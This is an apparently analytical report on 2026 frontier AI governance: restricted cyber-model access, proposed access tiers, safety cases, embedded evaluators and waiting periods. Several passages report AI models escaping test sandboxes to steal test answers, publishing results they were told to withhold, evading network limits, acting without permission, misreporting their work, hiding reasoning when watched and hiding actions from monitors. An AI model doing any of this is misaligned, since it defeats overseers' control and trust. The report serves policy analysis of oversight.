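| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers, from 26 June | The general public, since 9 July | Prohibited cyber and biology tasks |
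| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, from 3 September | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers, under OpenAI's September plan | Advanced cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mainly vetted defenders, from 30 September | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers | A version without cyber guardrails |

Developers now limit a general product to selected users for days or weeks, but they restrict dangerous functions to vetted users with no end date. The choice of users therefore matters more for those functions than it would in a short trial.

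### Who chooses the users?

OpenAI objected to the process it had just gone through, saying that government control of access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI did not name the participants and wrote only that it had shared their identities with the government. But *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, describes roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before it began.

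Officials have knowledge that a company lacks. They may know, for example, which water utility a foreign state has been probing or which supplier the armed forces depend on. A company that warns officials of a danger should also expect them to respond. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, put some of the responsibility for the scrutiny on Anthropic, whose chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

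But neither argument requires secrecy about who gets access or why. A business outside the group could not tell how to qualify, and might suspect that political friends got access first. That suspicion was easy to hold in June, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and the company was suing the government. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

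Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, went further, claiming that almost nobody in his field saw "any factual basis" for the action against Fable 5. That was an overstatement, since Amazon's researchers did get past the safeguards and Anthropic thought the bypass worth fixing. This gave the action some basis, but not enough to justify removing the product from everyone. Stamos also argued that the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China, whose models were still available to anyone who wanted to find the same flaws.

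Foreign defenders have fared worst. All eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing were American. The June expansion added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, but ten days later the directive cut off the foreign users. The first approvals to use Mythos 5 again went only to American organisations. Favouring American organisations is a poor way to protect even Americans, because companies around the world run the same software and an attack on one country's network can spread to another's.

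Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had admitted or invited about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those in need. It chose most of its new partners because a major attack on each could affect more than 100 million people. Its best answer for small defenders without access is that a clinic does not need the model if Microsoft uses it to repair Windows, but this would not fix mistakes in programs that the clinic's own technician wrote.

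Selective access can also entrench large companies. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could use Mythos Preview to improve them, while a competing start-up could not unless Anthropic admitted it too. Excluding the large companies would have made little sense, because they have unusually important code to protect. A developer can reduce their advantage by admitting smaller competitors on the same published criteria and keeping the exclusive period short.

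OpenAI gave a broader group access to its earlier cyber tools. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme let thousands of verified developers use GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions and gave defenders of critical infrastructure a more specialised model, Neowin reported. With more users, it is more likely that one will misuse the model or lose control of an account. But OpenAI keeps the weights and can close that account, so a mistake does not have the permanent effects of the LLaMA leak.

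Anthropic took a similar step on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Security teams, including small ones, can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides whom to admit. Glasswing members move to one of the three levels. The price has also fallen, from $25 and $125 per million tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

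### Tiers set by public bodies

Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that independent or public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define and supervise access tiers instead of companies. An international standards organisation would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

Anyone could use a system in the learning tier anonymously, and its developer could publish the weights. The exploration tier would be for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as systems become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use systems in the frontier tier, and the operator would record their use.

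The public body would assign a tier based on four things: the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a company could not get a powerful hacking model into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. A system at level 3, which acts for long periods with delegated authority, would move towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities were modest.

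The developer would have to provide evidence of safety, and the body could place a system one tier higher until the developer did so. This is close to strong precaution, but it applies to how widely a system is available rather than whether it is released. Published criteria would also address much of OpenAI's complaint about June, because a rejected applicant would know what to change.

The rule for assigning tiers fits the products of 2026 less well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a body that looked only at capability would put both in the frontier tier. Hundreds of millions of people would then lose Fable 5 because of abilities that its safeguards are designed to block. The same could happen to many programming assistants, which now work for long periods with little supervision.

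The public body could avoid this by judging each product together with its safeguards. It would then need a standard for how hard those safeguards must be to bypass. Toh and Jain propose testing whether safeguards survive an attacker's fine-tuning, which matters most for open weights, but they set no standard for jailbreaks of a model that stays on its developer's computers. A severity scale like the one Anthropic and its partners are drafting could supply part of that standard, provided someone other than the developers decides which score is too high.

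## July to December 2026: precautions before release

Access tiers and vetting apply only once a developer lets people outside the company use a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which models had affected the outside world before any release, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In the more serious one, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model and of the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test answers. In the other, an unreleased model got onto the internet and published its test results, which OpenAI had told it to keep private.

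Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this kind of accident to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. Staged release assumes that the developer decides how many people each stage exposes. If a model can leave its test environment, that assumption fails at the first stage, when the developer knows least about the model.

In another incident on 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

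A model can also cause harm without leaving the company. An employee could misuse a version that lacks safeguards. Developers use unreleased models to write the code for their successors, and Transformer warns that a model could quietly falsify results or steer researchers towards dead ends.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that could execute code or use internet tools, and let tasks resume only after assessing each one. It also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks on the latest models it planned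 to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a small-scale example of strong precaution, because doubt is enough reason to stop the work.

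The September incident revealed a gap in these defences. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, so the pause achieved more than a delay alone would have.

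Outsiders could confirm only part of this, and no outside body had to approve the restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

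### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not part of the pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later versions.

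This decision shows that poor results in internal tests can stop a launch. But the case was fairly easy, because OpenAI had evidence that the new model was worse than the one it would replace. It had been less cautious with the original Astra, when evidence of safety was missing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that the original Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, though without its advanced cyber functions. Under strong precaution, the testers' uncertainty would have been a reason to withhold that model too.

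### Safety cases and the three stages

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. They are a step towards requiring a safety case for training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one for training would argue that training does not reward misbehaviour, that the model cannot escape, and that monitors would catch it if it tried.

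The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence and safeguards OpenAI has in mind. Developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which it cannot progress further. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model scored on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. Developers should also store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

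OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that meets them might still be unsafe for employees or the public to use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, addressed those later steps. The policy divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. In effect, it extends staged release to include OpenAI's own employees as an early group of users, whose access also depends on a review.

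OpenAI changes its safeguards as a model moves from research to use by employees. During research, it does not yet trust the model's behaviour, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Isolation is less useful once employees use the model, because they need it to reach the internet, company messages and code. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the policy, OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. It can also stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of any delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

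An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is independent of OpenAI in the way the FDA is independent of a drug company.

### Outside assessors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a partial remedy on 12 September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan, which begins with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

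The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies, also includes independent assessments of safety controls. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

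Apollo's terms show how much independence such an arrangement can provide. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Before publishing anything it learns from an OpenAI employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI.

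thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Selected access can be enough to answer a chosen question, but an assessor who cannot explore freely may never learn that another question matters more. None of the reported terms lets an assessor stop a training run, so the assessors' influence depends on OpenAI's response to their findings and on public pressure. That pressure was growing. In November California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

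### How fast was Anthropic moving?

On 5 November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's broader estimate was about double, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

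According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Regulators who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

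The study is relevant to a threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which covers AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a warning to investors in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. The numbers are consistent with both views. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times what it was. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6.

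The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable. Readers cannot examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His second reason is serious, but withholding the details means that the public must trust METR. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

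### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but wanted development to slow enough for safety work to keep up. Unlike the pause letter of 2023, his plan lets companies keep building stronger models under certain conditions.

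InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out the principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
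5. The pace of development depends on progress in safeguards. The law would make it possible to block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in protection.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

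A wait limits how often the cycle can repeat. Even if AI could design and train a successor instantly, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A wait has much less effect when development is slower. If a generation takes six months, adding 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 8% and adding 90 days lengthens it by about half. If AI reduced development to two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the cycle to four weeks and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 104 days.

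These figures assume that nobody makes progress during the wait, but researchers could continue with older models, so the real delay would be shorter. The rule also does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and a single very large step could be more dangerous than several small ones.

The wait also has to be long enough for outsiders to learn something. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI would fit into neither. Those studies cover more than one model, but they suggest that outsiders could do only quick checks in two weeks.

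Anthropic chose a 14-day delay for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the delay and that even a limited one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Freedom Bunker adds that safety research is exempt.

Sources disagree about whether the rule has taken effect. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news, writes that Anthropic "now bars" new frontier models from such work for 14 days. But the Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, writes that Anthropic "will adopt" the wait, and InfoCom writes that the company plans to try one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental measure that the company would adopt. The better-sourced accounts suggest that the rule had not taken effect by the end of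 November.

Anthropic had already postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also reportedly paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker says the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

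Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less substantial relative to the acceleration METR found. Even if Anthropic lost six weeks of all progress every year, its rate of improvement would still be about 1.7 times the earlier rate, down from 1.9. The delay's value depends mostly on whether better security and alignment are in place when training starts.

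### OpenAI's capability thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it.

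Their second principle is that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would concern monitorability, or how reliably people or programs can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed at each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

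The table compares the proposals with strong precaution.

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | The proponent, that the activity is safe enough | Whoever can refuse permission | The activity waits |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Nobody has to prove safety for the wait to end | A qualified agency can intervene | The agency can extend the wait |
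| Amodei's fifth principle | Safeguards must have kept pace with abilities | Government or licensed testers supply evidence | The law allows a block on training or deployment |
| Anthropic's 14 days | Nobody has to prove safety for the wait to end | Anthropic supervises itself | Anthropic may choose to wait longer |
| OpenAI's thresholds | The developer, that safeguards are sufficient | Left open | The developer should not pass the threshold |

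OpenAI's second principle comes closest to strong precaution in where it places the burden of proof, but it gives no one the power to refuse permission. Amodei's waiting period makes it clearer who enforces the rule, but its condition is weaker because the model may start work when the period ends unless the agency objects. His fifth principle could supply a stronger condition if a law set the limits and required developers to prove they had met them.

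OpenAI's first principle goes beyond strong precaution in one respect. A developer who proved that a superintelligent system was aligned might still have to hold it back, because Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI should surpass people. The Statement on Superintelligence also required both safety and public support. OpenAI had taken a similar position on fully autonomous self-improvement in September, writing that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely" and that the decision also depended on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

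### Can anyone measure the threshold?

OpenAI's proposal has no number for the first threshold and no named enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such gaps are reasonable in a first proposal, but a developer cannot violate it until somebody supplies the details.

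OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 1.

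Perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text differently. Suppose one model treats "doorbell" as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in four. Another divides it into "door" and "bell" and gives each a probability of one in two. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Developers could avoid this by using the same text and averaging over letters rather than pieces. They would also have to keep the text out of the models' training data, which an independent body could do by keeping it secret.

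Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at research without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's answer is to combine perplexity with other tests. It has also published its own models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

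Monitorability is hard to measure too, since a model may write down less of its reasoning when watched. A developer would need evidence that monitoring works even when a model has a reason to avoid it.

### Who controls the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could stop it. He also fears that established companies will write rules that only firms with many lawyers can follow.

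Government officials suspended Fable 5 in June without publishing their reasons, which gives some support to the first concern. A waiting period that ends automatically limits officials' power better than a licence would, because the agency has to act to extend it. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would limit that power further. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed the new rules. Companies that helped write a lenient law could therefore still face stricter state laws and lawsuits.

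thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that the rules will be too weak. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could describe them so precisely that an unwilling company could not satisfy the wording and miss the point. The leading developers already test their models, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. The fifth principle could provide those consequences. But someone would have to decide how much safeguards must improve for a given increase in ability, and no common scale exists for that.

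Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes there in a personal capacity, argues that fear of AI self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful. Its author supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. The waiting period goes further than such laws, because it would also stop researchers from using a new model even if they checked everything it did. Defenders of the waiting period can reply that researchers need time to find out whether a new model is trustworthy before they rely on it, particularly if it might sabotage their work.

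### Rivals who do not wait

American competitors pose the most immediate problem for a company that slows down alone. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it dropped its pause commitment, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A legal rule that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage within the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

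A 90-day waiting period for American models would not bind Chinese developers. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for milder rules. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each generation of American models were delayed by 90 days and Chinese models were not, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The loss would be smaller if American researchers kept making progress with older models while they waited.

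Amodei's reply is to slow China too. He would block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He thinks these measures would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful. For that to be true, the controls would have to preserve more of the lead than the waiting periods used up. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, and this condition would matter less if both countries agreed to wait.
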